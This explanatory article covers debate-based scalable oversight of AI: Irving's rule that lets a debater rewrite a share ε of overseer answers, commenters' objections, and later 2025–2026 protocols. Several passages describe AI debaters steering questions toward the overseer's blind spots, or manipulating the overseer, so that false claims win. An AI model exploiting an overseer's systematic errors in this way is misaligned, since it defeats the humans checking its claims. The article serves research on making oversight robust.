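In a debate between AI systems, one system defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims, and another attacks a part that looks weak. They repeat this until they reach a question small enough for the overseer to answer. If the overseer makes systematic errors on such questions, the system defending a false claim can win.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a remedy in May 2025, in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*. He assumes that the overseer is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debate then has an extra rule:

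1. Alice and Bob receive the claim.
2. Bob commits to a test that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a share ε of all questions.
3. They debate as usual, and the overseer answers the questions that they reach.
4. If Bob's test marks one of those questions, Bob may replace the overseer's answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds under every possible set of errors up to the share ε. The overseer's real mistakes are one of those sets, so the claim cannot win because of them.

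Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, the overseer finds that 66 do, and the question about each paper makes up 0.05% of all questions. If ε is 0.5%, Bob can rewrite ten answers, which leaves 56 papers in support, so the claim still holds. If ε is 1%, he can rewrite 20, which leaves 46, and the claim no longer holds. An argument that needed every step to be right would fail if Bob could rewrite even one answer.

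Bob's test must give a verdict on every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, someone asks Cliff whether to reject the overseer's answer, then resets Cliff to its saved state to keep its verdicts consistent. To check that Cliff does not reject too often, they also ask it about a random sample of questions. But Cliff would have to work through much of the debate in advance. Irving would like to build Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not know how, because different branches of an argument can depend on the same question.

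The rule's effect is also less clear when the debaters have limited ability. Irving expects that it would then protect only against patterns of error that are easy to describe, such as "the overseer believes confident answers".

### Which questions count towards ε

The share ε depends on whether we count the questions people ordinarily receive or the questions trained debaters put to the overseer. Irving warns that the two can be very different, and that an overseer who is rarely wrong on ordinary questions may still be an unsafe judge of debates.

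Suppose the overseer is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but the debaters steer their debates so that 60% of the questions come from that 1%. The developer sets ε to 1%.

| Questions that ε refers to | Is the overseer wrong on at most 1% of them? | Share of answers in the debates that Bob can rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Yes | Up to 60% | Few claims can survive, including true ones |
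| Questions in the debates | No, on 60% | 1% | False claims can win |

Debaters have a reason to steer this way, because Alice can win with a false claim by finding questions that the overseer gets wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they cannot tell from this how many the overseer gets wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), also from the institute, assumes that human judgments are reliable enough on the questions that people actually judge.

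### Choosing ε

The guarantee does not apply if ε is lower than the overseer's true error rate, and even well-supported claims fail if ε is too high. In a comment on Irving's essay, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers.

Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes answer more accurately, and that comparing its answers with the overseer's gives some idea of ε. This also requires knowing which questions to sample, which he concedes is hard. The comparison misses any mistake that the team shares with the overseer. If the team corrects the overseer on 3% of questions and both are wrong on another 2%, the comparison gives an ε of 3% when the true value is 5%. Trusted answers would reveal the shared mistakes on the questions where such answers exist.

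Irving also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. He says this "isn't amazing". It gives developers as much protection as they can get while the system still makes progress, but they won't know whether that is enough.

Wei Dai also doubted that many important claims could survive. Suppose the overseer always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Questions that bear on this program are a tiny share of questions about all programs, so Bob can rewrite every relevant answer. Alice could then win only by proving the claim without the overseer. Irving's reply does not address this objection, which is strongest for specialised claims because their evidence comes from a narrow set of questions.

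Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. If a debater can manipulate the overseer, ε is not a fixed number that a developer can measure before the debates begin.

### Later debate protocols

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), published a month after Irving's essay, leaves it to future protocols to handle systematic errors in human input. Two papers from 2026 develop the related idea that a conclusion should not depend on a few answers.

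*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice loses if she relies on a fragile argument. Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, he wins at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 entries must then be false, so a random pick from them finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If she said that only 50 supported it, just one entry might be false, but Bob could then object that the argument is too fragile.

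A single debate has three rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of success, so it has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim. Repeating the debate 300 times gives a 99% chance of exposing the claim at least once, while checking every branch would take about 970,000 questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to questioning the overseer can do much better.

Their proof implies that the overseer's errors cannot overturn such an argument unless they affect at least 1 in 64 of the questions Bob might pick, weighted by how likely he is to pick each one. But Alice chooses the argument, and can build it from questions the overseer gets wrong. The protocol treats the overseer's judgments as correct by definition, so Alice would win.

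In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replace the two debaters with a single AI system, which commits to a record of all the overseer's answers that its conclusion relies on. A checker then compares a random sample of these answers with what the overseer actually says. The method works for conclusions that stay the same when up to a share ε of the answers change. If ε is 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of catching a record with more than 1% false entries. Unlike a share of ordinary questions, this ε is a property of the argument, so a developer can define it without knowing the overseer's error rate, but needs to know that rate to decide whether a tolerance of 1% is enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps against random errors but not against shared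 biases.
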